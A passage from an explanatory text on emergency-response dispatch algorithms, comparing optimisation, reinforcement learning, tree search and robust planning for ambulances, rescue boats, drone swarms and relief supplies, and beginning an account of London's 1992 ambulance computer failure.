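where *t* is the response time and *J* is the expected cost of facing future calls with the ambulances that remain. In the two-ambulance example, *J* is 15*p* if only ambulance 2 remains and 5*p* if only ambulance 1 does. Nearest-first is the same rule with *J* set to zero.

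In a disaster, the controller needs a much larger state, including water levels, blocked roads, fuel and how long each crew has worked. It may also need a different objective, since a few people can wait for hours even when the average response time is low.

Even the ambulance version grows quickly, because each extra ambulance doubles the number of busy-or-free combinations. Hua and Zaman's model, with 15 ambulances and 30 call locations, has about a million states. Choosing where responders wait involves far more possibilities. With 20 responders and 30 places, the first responder has 30 options, the next has 29, and so on down to 11, which Pettet and colleagues calculate as about 7.3 × 10²⁵ possible assignments. Checking them all at a billion per second would take over two billion years.

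The problem is somewhat easier than that number suggests, because the count treats swapping two identical ambulances as a new assignment. There are only about 30 million ways to choose which 20 places to fill, and fast algorithms can then work out which ambulance should drive to which place. Most of the computation goes into estimating how well each choice would perform across thousands of possible futures.

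### Exact optimisation

Exact optimisation writes the choice as equations and finds a plan that no other plan can beat. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if boat *i* goes to call *j* and 0 otherwise. The solver minimises the total travel time, which is the sum of *t*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢⱼ, where *t*ᵢⱼ is the time boat *i* takes to reach call *j*, while giving every call one boat and no boat more than one call. If both calls in the ambulance example are already waiting, this gives the 11-minute plan. Algorithms for such one-to-one matching date from the 1950s and are fast even with hundreds of boats.

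Real rescues are seldom one-to-one. A collapsed building may need a crane and a dog team at the same time, and one boat may collect people from several houses. For these problems, solvers often use branch and bound. The solver first works on an easier version of the problem in which a boat can be split, with half going to each of two houses. The solution gives a bound, a total time that no plan with whole boats can beat. The solver then picks one of the split boats and creates two branches, one where the boat goes to the first house and one where it does not. It calculates a new bound for each branch and drops any branch whose bound is worse than the best complete plan so far. When no branches remain, the best complete plan found is the best possible.

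The method guarantees that a plan respects every constraint in the model, such as a crew's maximum hours. If the solver has to stop early, it can also report how far its plan might be from the best one. But the number of branches can double with each decision. In their 2020 review, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues found that exact methods had worked on small cases but did not scale easily to realistic ones. For this reason, they reported, most researchers used heuristics, which are shortcuts that usually find a good plan without proving it is the best.

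The guarantee also covers only what the equations include. A solver that minimises travel time for today's calls will leave a district with no rescuers if no one there has called yet. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (2026) adds terms for preparedness, so that when an emergency comes in, the optimisation weighs the immediate response against an estimate of how each possible dispatch would affect the fleet's readiness for later calls. When an ambulance finishes a job, a similar calculation decides whether it should go to a waiting emergency or to a station, and which one. The estimate is a linear approximation, which makes the problem easier to solve but may be inaccurate when several ambulances leave the same area at once.

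### Learned policies

Reinforcement learning does most of the computing before the emergency. After each simulated dispatch, the software adjusts its estimate of *J* for the resulting situation. Once trained, it only needs to look up or calculate the learned values, which takes a fraction of a second.

Hua and Zaman trained a policy this way for an invented region with 5, 10 or 15 ambulances. Each of the 25 training rounds simulated 200,000 events, and obtaining a good policy with 15 ambulances took less than two minutes. The policies beat nearest-first by about three seconds on average, a small gain that needs no extra ambulances. Hua and Zaman also describe earlier work in which departing from nearest-first reduced the share of late arrivals by 18%, so the benefit may look larger to a service that measures late arrivals than to one that measures average response time.

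The main weakness is that the policy is fitted to the simulated world it was trained in. Pettet and colleagues warn that a city may change before the policy is deployed, and that the policy may perform poorly when failures occur that were absent from training.

Training can also produce a policy that merely reproduces the nearest-first rule. *OPTIC-ER* (2025), a dispatch system for underserved African communities, uses the reward 1 − *α*(*t* − *t*\*), where *t* is the travel time from the chosen facility and *t*\* is the best available time. The highest reward therefore always goes to the fastest suitable facility. Each training episode ends after a single dispatch, so the reward never includes the effect on later calls. The system's input already lists how much slower each facility is than the best one, so sorting that list would give the ideal answer without any learning.

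### Online planning

Online planning does the computing when the decision comes up, and only for the current situation. A common method is Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out possible futures and compares how they end. The 2019 dispatch system for Nashville worked in these steps:

1. A prediction model, updated with the latest incidents, generates ten possible sequences of future incidents.
2. The software lists the free ambulances whose response time is within a set multiple of the nearest one's, usually 1.5. If the nearest ambulance is 4 minutes away, one that is 6 minutes away is still a candidate.
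3. For each candidate and each sequence, it simulates what would follow. It builds a tree in which each branch is a dispatch, and later response times count for less.
4. It averages the results over the ten sequences and picks the candidate with the lowest cost.

To save time, the software tries alternatives for only a limited number of dispatches, then sends the nearest ambulance to each later simulated incident. In most tests, it tried alternatives only for the current dispatch.

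Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested the system on 1,386 traffic accidents from early 2017, first with Nashville's full fleet of 26 responders and then with smaller fleets. The last column of the table averages the savings over all the accidents.

| Responders | Accidents with a changed response time | Average saving for those accidents | Average saving over all 1,386 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 5 | 38.7 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
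| 13 | 14 | 2.2 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 6 | 99 | 15.9 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| 3 | 150 | 34.9 seconds | 3.8 seconds |

With a full fleet, nearest-first was almost always good enough. The search mattered more as ambulances became scarce. That is encouraging for disasters, but the study covered ordinary accidents on open roads. The researchers also chose the settings that saved the most time for each fleet size, so the savings may be smaller on new data.

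The averages do not show some bad outcomes. In the test with 13 responders, help took over 200 seconds longer to reach one accident than it would have under nearest-first. The model did not include severity, so it could delay help for a dying patient as easily as for someone with a sprained wrist.

Each decision took less than 0.4 seconds on average. Because the software runs a new search for each decision, its model can be updated between decisions without retraining. If a bridge closes, someone updates the map and the next search takes it into account. But the search results depend on how accurately the software simulates what could happen, and the search becomes slow when it has to reposition a whole fleet instead of choosing one ambulance.

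### Dividing the decision

Decentralised planning lets each vehicle choose for itself. In Pettet and colleagues' version, every ambulance carries a computer, builds its own search tree and needs only occasional contact with the others. This is useful when the network fails. After an explosion in Nashville in 2020, damaged communications hampered emergency response for four days. However, each ambulance must predict what the others will do. If two ambulances each predict that the other will stay put, they may set off for the same house.

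The software can also coordinate vehicles by auction. It announces a task, each vehicle bids the time it would need, and the lowest bid wins. If it auctions X alone, ambulance 1 bids 4 minutes and ambulance 2 bids 6, which leads to the same 19-minute plan as before. In 1979 the engineer Dimitri Bertsekas proposed a better design, which auctions all the tasks together and raises the price of any task that several bidders want. Both ambulances prefer X, but ambulance 1 would lose only 1 minute by taking Y instead, while ambulance 2 would lose 9. Ambulance 2 therefore outbids ambulance 1 for X, and the total falls to 11 minutes. This design takes several rounds of messages, which may be difficult on a failing radio network.

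Hierarchical planning divides the area into regions. Pettet and colleagues divided Nashville according to where past incidents had happened. A high-level planner estimated waiting times and allocated ambulances to each region, then a separate tree search positioned them within it. In their simulations, hierarchical planning gave the shortest response times, followed by decentralised and then centralised planning. Hierarchical planning requires fewer guesses about other vehicles' behaviour but needs working communications within each region.

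### Nashville and Seattle

The hierarchical planner still took two to four minutes per decision, and a district could be without an ambulance for that whole time. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Coordination for Emergency Responder Stationing* (Sivagnanam, Pettet and colleagues, 2024) kept the regions but replaced the search with learned policies. The system always sends the nearest ambulance to a call and changes only where the others wait.

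The system plans hierarchically, first within regions and then between them. In each region, a neural network takes in how soon every ambulance could reach every depot and how many incidents to expect nearby. It scores each pairing of an ambulance with a depot, and a matching algorithm picks the combination with the highest total score, allowing one ambulance per depot. A second network sets how many ambulances each region should have, and an exact optimisation step chooses which ones should change region to keep total driving time as short as possible.

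The high-level network was hard to train because each response time reflects conditions in only one region and is a poor measure of how well responders are split across the city. The researchers instead trained the high-level network on the regional networks' estimates of future response times, giving more weight to regions where they expected more incidents.

The Nashville test used 36 depots, nine hospitals and 24, 26 or 28 ambulances. The researchers generated 60 sequences of incidents from historical data, each covering 11 days and about 1,900 incidents, and used 50 for training and 10 for testing. A decision took 0.22 seconds on average, compared with three minutes for the tree search. Average response times were 5 seconds shorter than with the tree search when the city was divided into five regions, and 13 seconds shorter with seven. The average response took about 4.8 minutes, so these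 are reductions of roughly 2% and 5%.

In Seattle the new system beat the tree search by 10 seconds on average. The researchers did not know how many ambulances the city had, so they assumed about 25. The data were also sparse, with about 240 incidents in nine days.

The speed-up is convincing, but the gain in response time is less consistent. With six regions, the difference from tree search was not statistically significant for two of the three fleet sizes in each city. In Seattle, with six regions and 25 ambulances, the new system also did not differ significantly from a simple rule that fills the depots where the most incidents are expected nearby. Each comparison used only ten sequences, so the tests could easily miss a small difference.

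When Sivagnanam and colleagues trained one network for all of Nashville instead of dividing the city into regions, average response times were 66 seconds longer. Training was slow even with regions. A region with up to eight depots took about a day, larger ones took up to 14 days, and the high-level network took another two.

The researchers also added random errors of up to about 20% to the expected incident rates and travel times, and response times barely changed. This suggests that the policy can tolerate a busy evening or a moderately bad forecast. The study did not test anything like a flood that cuts the city in half and makes some trips impossible. It also assumed that treating a patient on the scene always takes 20 minutes.

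### What followed

In later work, *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty*, Lin, Long and Nguyen (2026) ask when to send two ambulances to the same cardiac arrest. Sending two every time protects against one getting stuck in traffic but leaves fewer for other patients. Their system learns travel times from past trips and sends a second ambulance only when an optimistic estimate of the gap between the two routes exceeds a threshold. In tests on Hong Kong's historical records and in simulations, it balanced response time against ambulance use better than fixed territories or methods based on Google's travel times.

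*A Game-Theoretic Spatio-Temporal Reinforcement Learning Framework for Collaborative Public Resource Allocation* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies how units with limited capacity can serve a moving crowd together. All units share one reward, the total number of people they serve, so a unit earns nothing extra by moving to a busy spot that others already cover. The researchers prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. Their method covered 3% to 26% more people than the strongest heuristic on crowd data from a Beijing theme park, and 0.4% to 40% more on citywide taxi data.

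It also beat the branch-and-bound solver at the theme park. The solver probably stopped early or worked from imperfect forecasts, since no method can beat a true optimum on the same problem with the same information. For rescue, the more serious limitation is that Lei and colleagues ignore travel time. That may be acceptable for a mobile service that spends hours in one place, but a rescue boat may spend most of its time travelling.

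### A drone swarm that reallocates itself

*Mission Capability-Aware UAV Swarm Coordination for Autonomous Disaster Response* (Shakeel, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) applies many of these ideas directly to disasters. An aircraft high above the disaster area controls a swarm of rescue drones, using the same radio signal to sense the ground and to communicate with the drones. The design is fully automatic.

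The controller first builds a map of victim density, disaster intensity, environmental difficulty (such as debris or fire), communication quality and physical accessibility. It scales each feature from 0 to 1, groups similar neighbouring locations into regions, and averages each feature over the region. A region's demand is

*D* = *w*₁(victims) + *w*₂(intensity) + *w*₃(difficulty) + *w*₄(1 − communication) + *w*₅(1 − accessibility),

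where the weights add up to 1. The formula 1 − e^(−*kD*) then converts demand into a capability requirement, with *k* setting how steeply the requirement rises. If *D* is 0.68 and *k* is 2, for example, the requirement is about 0.74.

The controller also gives each drone a capability score, which is a weighted average of its sensing quality, communication quality, remaining flight time and spare workload, multiplied by a factor that falls as the battery drains. A drone that averages 0.80 and has a battery factor of 0.84 scores 0.67. A region has enough capability when its drones' scores add up to at least its requirement, so this region would need a second drone. The initial assignment minimises a weighted sum of the regions' shortfalls and the distances the drones must fly.

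As conditions change, a learned policy picks a region that needs help, and a fixed rule picks which drone to send. The rule considers only drones whose current region would still meet its own requirement without them. Suppose a region needs a total score of 0.75 and has drones scoring 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. Losing the 0.5 drone would leave it with 0.7, so that drone has to stay, but either of the others can go. Among the eligible drones, the rule favours high capability, a short flight and a light workload.

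This protects donor regions well when there are enough drones overall. But if every region is short, none qualifies as a donor and the transfer rule moves no drones, even if one region is barely short and another has almost no help. The initial assignment, by contrast, can spread a shortage across regions.

### Waiting for 90% confidence

Before committing drones, the controller checks that the mapping model's average confidence in each region is at least 0.90. The paper gives two versions of this rule. In one, if any region falls short, the controller treats the whole map as uncertain and keeps observing before it commits the swarm. In the other, it commits drones to the regions that pass while it observes the rest again. Under the first, stricter version, one smoke-covered district might delay help everywhere.

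As with the flood alarm, the right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake does, and here a mistake wastes little time. The simulated area is one kilometre square and the drones fly at up to 20 metres per second, so a drone could fly to the wrong region and back in less than two and a half minutes, even between opposite corners. Unless the extra observations needed to reach 90% confidence take only seconds, it would often be better to send a drone at 70% and let it look more closely. Smoke and rubble make sensing harder, so the places that take longest to reach 90% may be among the worst hit.

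Averaging can also hide parts of a region where the model's confidence is very low. If 90% of a region has a confidence of 0.97 and the rest has 0.27, the average is 0.90 and the whole region passes.

A region's average victim density can also obscure a small pocket with many victims. For example, a region of 100 map cells might have the maximum density of 1 in five cells and no victims in the rest, for an average of 0.05. A region of ten cells with a density of 0.2 throughout would have an average four times as high but fewer than half as many victims. The grouping step may put the small pocket into its own region, which would solve the problem, but the paper does not test how reliably it does so.

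### Who sets the weights?

Shakeel and colleagues let the system's designer choose the weights and do not report the values they used. The choice can reverse the controller's priorities. For example, an empty industrial site might score 0 for victims and 0.9 on the other four terms, while a housing estate scores 0.9 for victims and 0.5 on the rest. With equal weights, the site has a demand of 0.72 and the estate 0.58. If victims get a weight of 0.6 and the other terms 0.1 each, the site's demand falls to 0.36 and the estate's rises to 0.74.

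The ranking changes so easily because the formula adds the terms together. Wreckage and bad radio reception can therefore count as demand for rescue even where there is nobody to rescue. Multiplying the other terms by victim density would prevent this, but it would make the controller ignore places where its sensors have missed people.

### The simulated results

The simulation used 50 drones, ten regions and 100 to 700 victims. The researchers compared their method with a greedy rule, rules based only on battery level or distance, and random assignment.

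| Method | Mission time with 700 victims | Missions that succeeded | Reassignments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability matching | 60 minutes | 98% | 4 |
| Greedy | 72 minutes | 93% | 7 |
| Battery level | 84 minutes | 90% | 9 |
| Distance | 90 minutes | 87% | 11 |
| Random | 105 minutes | 80% | 15 |

The method did best on every measure, but the baselines were weak, since none was an exact solver, a tree search or another learned policy. The paper also does not test the method without its learned component, so the improvement might come entirely from the capability scores and the transfer rule.

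Drones were also plentiful. The formula keeps every region's requirement below 1, however many victims there are, so two drones that score at least 0.5 each can satisfy any region. At that score, 20 of the 50 drones would be enough for all ten regions. The simulation may therefore be a poor guide to real disasters, where there are too few rescuers to help everyone at once.

The reported flight distance and flight time are hard to reconcile. With 700 victims, the total distance is about 990 metres, or 20 metres per drone if it covers the whole swarm. The average flight time is 18 minutes, so either the drones hovered for nearly all of it or the two figures measure different things.

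The paper's model of rescue delay assumes that victims in a region get help at a rate proportional to the total capability score of the drones there. But a drone can only do things like find someone on a roof or drop a life jacket, and a boat crew usually has to bring the person down. The system has had no field trial, so it is unknown whether a higher capability score would get that crew there sooner.

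## When should it change a plan that is already under way?

Suppose a rescue boat has room for ten people. It is 10 minutes from house A, where four people are stuck, and 15 minutes from house B, where six are stuck. The houses are 20 minutes apart, and loading takes 5 minutes. Each person at A has a 1% risk of dying for every minute of waiting. At B the risk per minute is *r*, which the controller has to estimate from calls and water levels. For simplicity, the risks add up minute by minute.

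If the boat goes to A first, it reaches A after 10 minutes and B after 35. The expected number of deaths is 4 × 10 × 0.01 + 6 × 35 × *r*, or 0.4 + 210*r*. If it goes to B first, it reaches B after 15 minutes and A after 40, and the expected number of deaths is 1.6 + 90*r*. The two numbers are equal when *r* is 1%.

| Risk per minute at B | Expected deaths, A first | Expected deaths, B first |
|---|---|---|
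| 0.9% | 2.29 | 2.41 |
| 1.0% | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 1.1% | 2.71 | 2.59 |
| 1.25% | 3.03 | 2.73 |
| 2.0% | 4.60 | 3.40 |

Now suppose new calls and readings move the estimate back and forth between 0.9% and 1.1% every half minute. A controller that always follows the current best plan sends the boat towards A, then B, then A again. On open water the boat zigzags towards a point between the houses. After ten minutes, when it could have been at A, it is still about 8 minutes away, and if the estimate keeps changing like this, it will reach neither house. With *r* at about 1%, each lost minute adds 0.1 expected deaths, so the switching has added about 0.8. Going to the wrong house first would have added only 0.12.

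The problem mostly disappears if each estimate lasts a minute or longer. By then the boat is close enough to A that an estimate of 1.1% no longer justifies turning round. After five minutes, *r* would have to exceed about 1.9%. The controller therefore dithers only when two plans are almost equally good and it replans very often.

Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, identifies the same causes in robots, along with limited visibility and drifting weights. Howard calls the alternating first step "action flip-flop" and the constant rewriting of a route "plan churn", and warns that both can waste critical time near victims. Howard suggests short commitments, a margin for switching, and smoothing the estimates over time. The examples are small grid worlds built to demonstrate the behaviour, so they show how it arises but not how often it happens in real robots.

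### Margins, commitments and rolling plans

With a switching margin, the controller changes the plan only if the new one is better by some minimum amount. If the boat needs an expected gain of 0.3 lives to switch from A to B, the switch point at the start rises from 1% to 1.25%. To switch from B back to A, *r* would have to fall below 0.75%. An estimate of *r* that fluctuates between 0.9% and 1.1% then doesn't change the plan.

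The margin does harm when a real change is small. If *r* truly rises to 1.2%, going to B first would save 0.24 lives, but the margin keeps the boat heading to A. If the estimates are right, the loss on this one decision can't exceed 0.3 lives, though a controller with sixty boats may lose that much many times.

Some systems use a percentage instead. In *Exploiting Aggregate Programming in a Multi-Robot Service Prototype* (2026), a robot takes over another's task only if doing so improves the score by at least a set percentage. This works well for a single task but is risky for a whole city's plan. If 50 people are expected to die under the current plan, a 20% margin would rule out a change that saves nine of them.

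It also helps to separate the decision to look for a new plan from the decision to adopt it. In one run of *UMBRELLA* (2026), a system for coordinating teams of robots, the software was set to search for alternatives if the predicted completion time rose above 13.7 seconds, 20% more than the original prediction. The prediction rose to 14.2 seconds, so the software searched. The best new plan would have taken 16.4 seconds, so the robots kept the old one.

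A commitment period bans switching for a fixed time. It stops flicker completely, but it also blocks urgent changes. Suppose the boat commits to A for five minutes and *r* jumps to 2% after the first minute. From that moment on, expected deaths are about 3.4 if the boat turns round at once and about 4.4 if it turns only when the commitment ends. Under the 0.3-life margin, the boat could have turned immediately, because the gain was about one life.

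In rolling replanning, a controller might plan the next hour, carry out the first ten minutes of that plan, and then plan again with fresh data. On that schedule, it waits five minutes on average to replan after news of a levee breach. The method in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) shortens this wait by replanning whenever a robot's health status changes, as well as at a slow regular interval. It also penalises the total number of changed assignments, so the optimiser tends to move only the few robots that the fault affects. A larger penalty makes the plan steadier but slower to respond.

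*Integrating LLMs and Digital Twins for Adaptive Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Construction* (2025) combines a penalty for changing the plan with a strict rule that robots must finish any task they have started. The rule makes sense for a half-built wall, but if a boat's journey counts as a started task, the boat can never turn round, however dangerous B becomes.

Ambulance researchers often assume that an assignment stays fixed once a crew is on its way. *Operation of an ambulance fleet under uncertainty* (2022) describes two ways to change an assignment en route, but its models include neither. A dispatcher can divert the ambulance to a new call, or replace it with one that has just become free. *A Realistic Discrete Event Simulation model for Ambulance Location and Deployment* (2026) also rules out both, so a crew on its way to a minor injury can't divert to a cardiac arrest. Fixed assignments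 may cause delays, since in simulations of a Dutch region, more ambulances reached patients on time when dispatchers could reconsider assignments.

A controller can also delay committing to an assignment. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Assignment Under Distribution Shifts* (2026) gives its planner a "wait" action, which leaves a request open to keep robots free for later requests. Leaving a request open carries no immediate penalty, but there is a large penalty if it can no longer be served. A rescue controller would need to penalize waiting too, because people at A and B are at risk every minute.

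### When the model itself is out of date

So far, the controller has had noisy estimates but a correct model of the world. The Markov decision process in the previous section had fixed transition probabilities, such as the chance that an ambulance crosses a bridge within ten minutes, and a flood can make them wrong. In a *non-stationary* decision process, these probabilities change over time, so a policy that worked well last month may now send ambulances into standing traffic.

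In 2024, researchers at Vanderbilt University published two methods for making decisions when there isn't yet time to learn a new policy. They used emergency response as a motivating example in both papers, but tested the methods on simple control problems and toy grid worlds.

The first, by Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, starts by measuring how much the world has changed. If *P*₀ is the old set of transition probabilities and *P*ₜ the current one, they assume that for every state *s* and action *a*,

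Σ |*P*ₜ(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) − *P*₀(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)| ≤ *η*,

where the sum runs over every possible next state *s*′. Say an ambulance used to cross the bridge on time 95% of the time and now manages it 40% of the time. The chance of being on time has fallen by 0.55 and the chance of being late has risen by 0.55, so the change is 1.1. The largest possible value is 2.

They prove that if *η* is small, the best achievable value of each action can't have changed much. The difference is at most *γηR*/(1 − *γ*)², where *R* is the largest possible reward and *γ* is the discount factor, which sets how much the next step's reward counts compared with the present one. They acknowledge that this bound is loose. With *γ* = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, no two values can differ by more than 200 anyway, and the bound falls below 200 only if *η* is less than about 0.02, which corresponds to a shift of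 about one percentage point in the probabilities. The theorem therefore gives no assurance after a change as large as a bridge collapse, so the case for the method depends on its experiments.

### Mixing old values with a fresh search

The method itself is simple. A policy learned earlier has a value *Q*₀(*s*, *a*) for each action, the total reward it expected in the old world. A new Monte Carlo tree search, using an updated simulator, produces its own estimate *G*ₜ(*s*, *a*). The controller picks the action with the highest

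*αQ*₀(*s*, *a*) + (1 − *α*)*G*ₜ(*s*, *a*).

If *α* is 1, the controller uses only the old values, and if *α* is 0, it uses only the search. The old values come from long training, but they describe the world before it changed. The search describes the current world, but it may be inaccurate because it has to stop after a few seconds.

Suppose the old values are 8 for the bridge and 5 for the ring road, and a quick search gives new values of 2 and 6. With *α* = 0.5, the totals are 5 and 5.5, so the ambulance takes the ring road. With *α* = 0.75, the totals are 6.5 and 5.25, so the ambulance takes the bridge.

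One test was cart-pole, a standard problem in which software balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 2,500 steps. The researchers trained a policy under normal gravity and then made gravity stronger. They also tested AlphaZero, a game-playing method that uses a trained neural network inside its search.

| Gravity (m/s²) | Old policy | Search alone | AlphaZero | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
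| 9.8 (normal) | 2,500 | 846 | 2,403 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 2,500 | 918 | 2,279 | 2,500 |
| 50 | 22 | 779 | 1,920 | 2,500 |
| 500 | 7 | 112 | 626 | 955 |

At a gravity of 50, the old policy was almost useless by itself but still improved the search a great deal. When the researchers made the pole heavier instead, AlphaZero did better than the combination at two of the four new weights. In a game about walking along a slippery cliff edge, the combination scored exactly the same as search alone, and in a moon-landing game it matched the old policy. In those games, the benefit came only from choosing the better of the two methods, not from mixing them.

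Pettet and colleagues chose *α* by running short simulations with several values and keeping the best, which took 80 seconds in their set-up. Updating the old policy's network took 430 seconds, and updating AlphaZero's took almost nine hours. The method is therefore relatively quick, but it needs a simulator that already reflects the change. When the researchers tried simulators with errors in the gravity setting, the combination still beat AlphaZero in most cases. Those errors were milder than a missing bridge, because only one number was wrong and the simulator's structure was still right.

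### Caution where the model is unsure

*Act as You Learn* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents the other 2024 method, adaptive Monte Carlo tree search, which can be used without knowing what has changed. The method learns a new model while it acts, and plans cautiously wherever that model is still unreliable.

The controller distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, as when no boat has used a street since the flood. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains even with plenty of data, as when drifting debris blocks a street on some trips but not others. To tell them apart, the controller uses many versions of a neural network to predict the same event. If the predictions differ from one version to another, the controller lacks data, but if every version predicts a similarly wide range of outcomes, the event itself is random.

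During the search, the software compares these uncertainties with those of the old model. If the new model's uncertainties are at most slightly higher, it simulates the next step normally with the new model. Otherwise, it assumes the worst outcome that the old model allows. As boats report back from more streets, it plans normally in more of the town. But the worst case can only include dangers that the old model contains. If that model doesn't include bridge collapses, even the most cautious search will ignore that risk when it routes an ambulance.

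Luo and colleagues tested the method on three grid worlds where the ground became more or less slippery. In the cliff world, the agent originally moved in the intended direction 70% of the time. When this fell to 40%, adaptive search scored 0.778, while ordinary search with the old model scored −0.518. Across the three worlds, adaptive search had a higher average score in 16 of the 18 settings than an older method that always plans for the worst, even when that method knew the true new probabilities. Many of these differences were small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Adaptive search took 4 to 7 seconds per decision, while the older method took 20 to 25.

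Caution sometimes lowered the score. When one of the worlds, a frozen lake, stopped being slippery, adaptive search scored 0.782, while ordinary search with the outdated model scored 0.988. Ordinary search also scored higher in some versions of a narrow bridge with holes on both sides, where no route was safe and caution could help little.

### If nobody raises the alarm

Luo and colleagues' adaptive search assumes that "the agent knows that a change has occurred". They suggest that an anomaly detector could supply the alert, which starts the new model and the cautious phase. Without an alert, the controller would keep planning with the old model, much like the ordinary search that scored −0.518 on the cliff.

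In a disaster, the alert may come late. With the call-counting alarm described earlier, a controller would keep sending ambulances down flooded roads for about 40 minutes after a levee breach. After a false alarm, it would plan for the worst on an ordinary evening and might avoid good routes.

The Vanderbilt group later built a benchmark, *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), that separates these situations. An agent can learn nothing about a change, learn only that something has changed, or receive an updated model. When the pole in cart-pole grew heavier at every step, ordinary search scored 703 with up-to-date information and 149 without it. The combination of old values and search, with *α* at 0.25, was the best method with the information, scoring 1,392, but one of the weaker ones without it, scoring 109.

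Better information did not always help. AlphaZero scored slightly lower with it in the same test, and so did ordinary search on a frozen lake that gradually became more slippery. Neither of the 2024 methods scored best in every test. On a lake where the agent moved as intended 60% of the time, for instance, the older worst-case method scored 0.88 and adaptive search 0.56. The benchmark does not settle the main question about adaptive search, because Keplinger and colleagues list it as needing an alert and do not compare its results with and without one.

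In *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026), the agent detects changes itself. At regular intervals, it chooses actions at random for a whole episode (one complete run of the task) and uses the results only to test whether rewards or transition probabilities have shifted. If they have, it discards what it has learned and starts again. The random actions are necessary because a good policy rarely takes actions that were estimated to be bad, so the agent might never detect that one of them had become good.

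The researchers also examined MASTER, the leading earlier method that needs no advance knowledge of the changes. They calculated that its detector could not react until at least 1.4 × 10¹⁹ episodes had passed. At one episode per second, that would take over 30 times the age of the universe. DARLING earned the highest rewards on all ten of their test problems.

These tests ran for 50,000 episodes each. If each dispatch counted as an episode, even one dispatch a minute would take about 35 days to reach that number, and most floods are over by then. Sending an ambulance to a random address as an experiment would also be unacceptable, but a drone could do some of this probing cheaply by checking roads that no vehicle has used recently. A controller that discards its policy during a flood would need a simpler fallback while it learns a new one.

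Another option is to always plan as if the model might be wrong. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2026) presents a tree search that allows for errors in the simulator's transition probabilities and rewards. Dam and colleagues prove that its estimates converge about as fast as those of ordinary tree search, with the error roughly halving when the number of simulations quadruples. A controller using this method doesn't have to wait for an alert. But robust planning generally protects only against errors up to the size its designers allowed for, and it may be needlessly cautious when the simulator is right.

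### Six relief centres and a hidden disruption

*CoRe-MARL* (Chowdhury, Prapti and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to relief supplies. Six centres receive perishable goods such as food. Each day, every centre decides how much to hand out locally, keep, and ship to each of the others. Shipments take one to four days. The centres get no information about whether the disruption will fade, get worse or strike again. Each centre's neural network has a memory, which it updates daily from the centre's own stock, demand and deliveries, and from the share of demand that every centre met the day before.

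All centres receive the same daily reward. It is twice the share of demand met at the worst-served centre, minus three times the average gap between each centre's share and the mean, minus four times any shortfall in total service below 60%. The researchers trained the networks for 30,000 episodes on 160 simulated disruptions, then applied them without retraining to a reconstruction of Hurricane Ian, which hit south-west Florida in 2022.

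| Method | Demand met at the worst-served centre | Total demand met |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 27.6% | 72.6% |
| Equal sharing of surplus | 41.9% | 74.9% |
| CoRe-MARL | 45.4% | 68.6% |

Equal sharing is a simple rule in which each centre serves local people first and then splits what is left equally among the other five. It achieved most of the improvement for the worst-served centre and met the most demand overall. CoRe-MARL did somewhat better for the worst-served centre but met 6.3 percentage points less of the total demand. This trade-off follows from the reward, which gives no direct credit for total service above 60%.

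In Charlotte County, the worst affected, 35% of demand was met without sharing and 55% with CoRe-MARL. In Lee County, which had supplies to spare, the share of demand met fell from 92% to 77%. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend limiting how far a donor's own service may drop.

The hurricane test is harder than repeating the training scenarios because none of the counties followed a pattern from training. But the researchers estimated demand and supply from power cuts and applications for federal aid, so the test doesn't show how real deliveries would have changed. On new simulated disruptions of the familiar types, the advantage over equal sharing at the worst-served centre was not statistically significant.

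The study also does not show that remembering past days helped the centres work out what kind of disruption they faced. The other learning method in the comparison had the same kind of memory and did worse, which suggests that training the centres together helped. To measure how much memory helped, the researchers would have to train the same system without it.

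## What happened when London automated ambulance allocation in 1992?

At 7 a.m. on Monday 26 October 1992, the London Ambulance Service began to rely on software to choose which ambulance to send to each emergency. By the following afternoon, staff were choosing the ambulances themselves again. The software followed programmers' fixed rules and did not learn. Its main rule was to propose the nearest free ambulance, so the case shows how badly even a simple rule can work when the data are wrong.

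The fullest account is South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993). The head of another ambulance service led the inquiry, with a computer auditor and a specialist in industrial disputes.

### From paper forms to automatic proposals

Under the old system, call takers wrote the details of each emergency on a paper form and looked up the address in a map book. A conveyor belt carried the forms to a colleague, who removed duplicates and passed the rest to an allocator for one of London's three divisions. The allocator kept track of the ambulances on paper and chose one, and a colleague dispatched it by telephone or radio. The national standard allowed three minutes for the whole process.

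The new system was meant to take less than one minute in simple cases. Equipment in each ambulance would transmit its position, and the crew would press buttons to report its status, such as whether it was free. The software would then propose an ambulance. If that ambulance could arrive within 11 minutes, the call taker could accept the proposal and send it. Otherwise a specialist allocator would decide. This was approval mode as defined above, although managers wanted the process to be as automatic as possible. No other British emergency service had automated the process to this extent.

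The service missed its deadline of 8 January 1992 and introduced the system in parts over the following months. Staff took calls on the computer, but human allocators still chose the ambulances, with paper records as a backup. Many faults appeared during this period. Radio blackspots and faulty equipment produced wrong vehicle positions, and the radio channels became overloaded when crews changed shift. Some crews took a different vehicle from the one the software had allocated. Bugs sometimes made the software miss the nearest ambulance, and an error in one formula stopped it from identifying every 53rd vehicle in the fleet.

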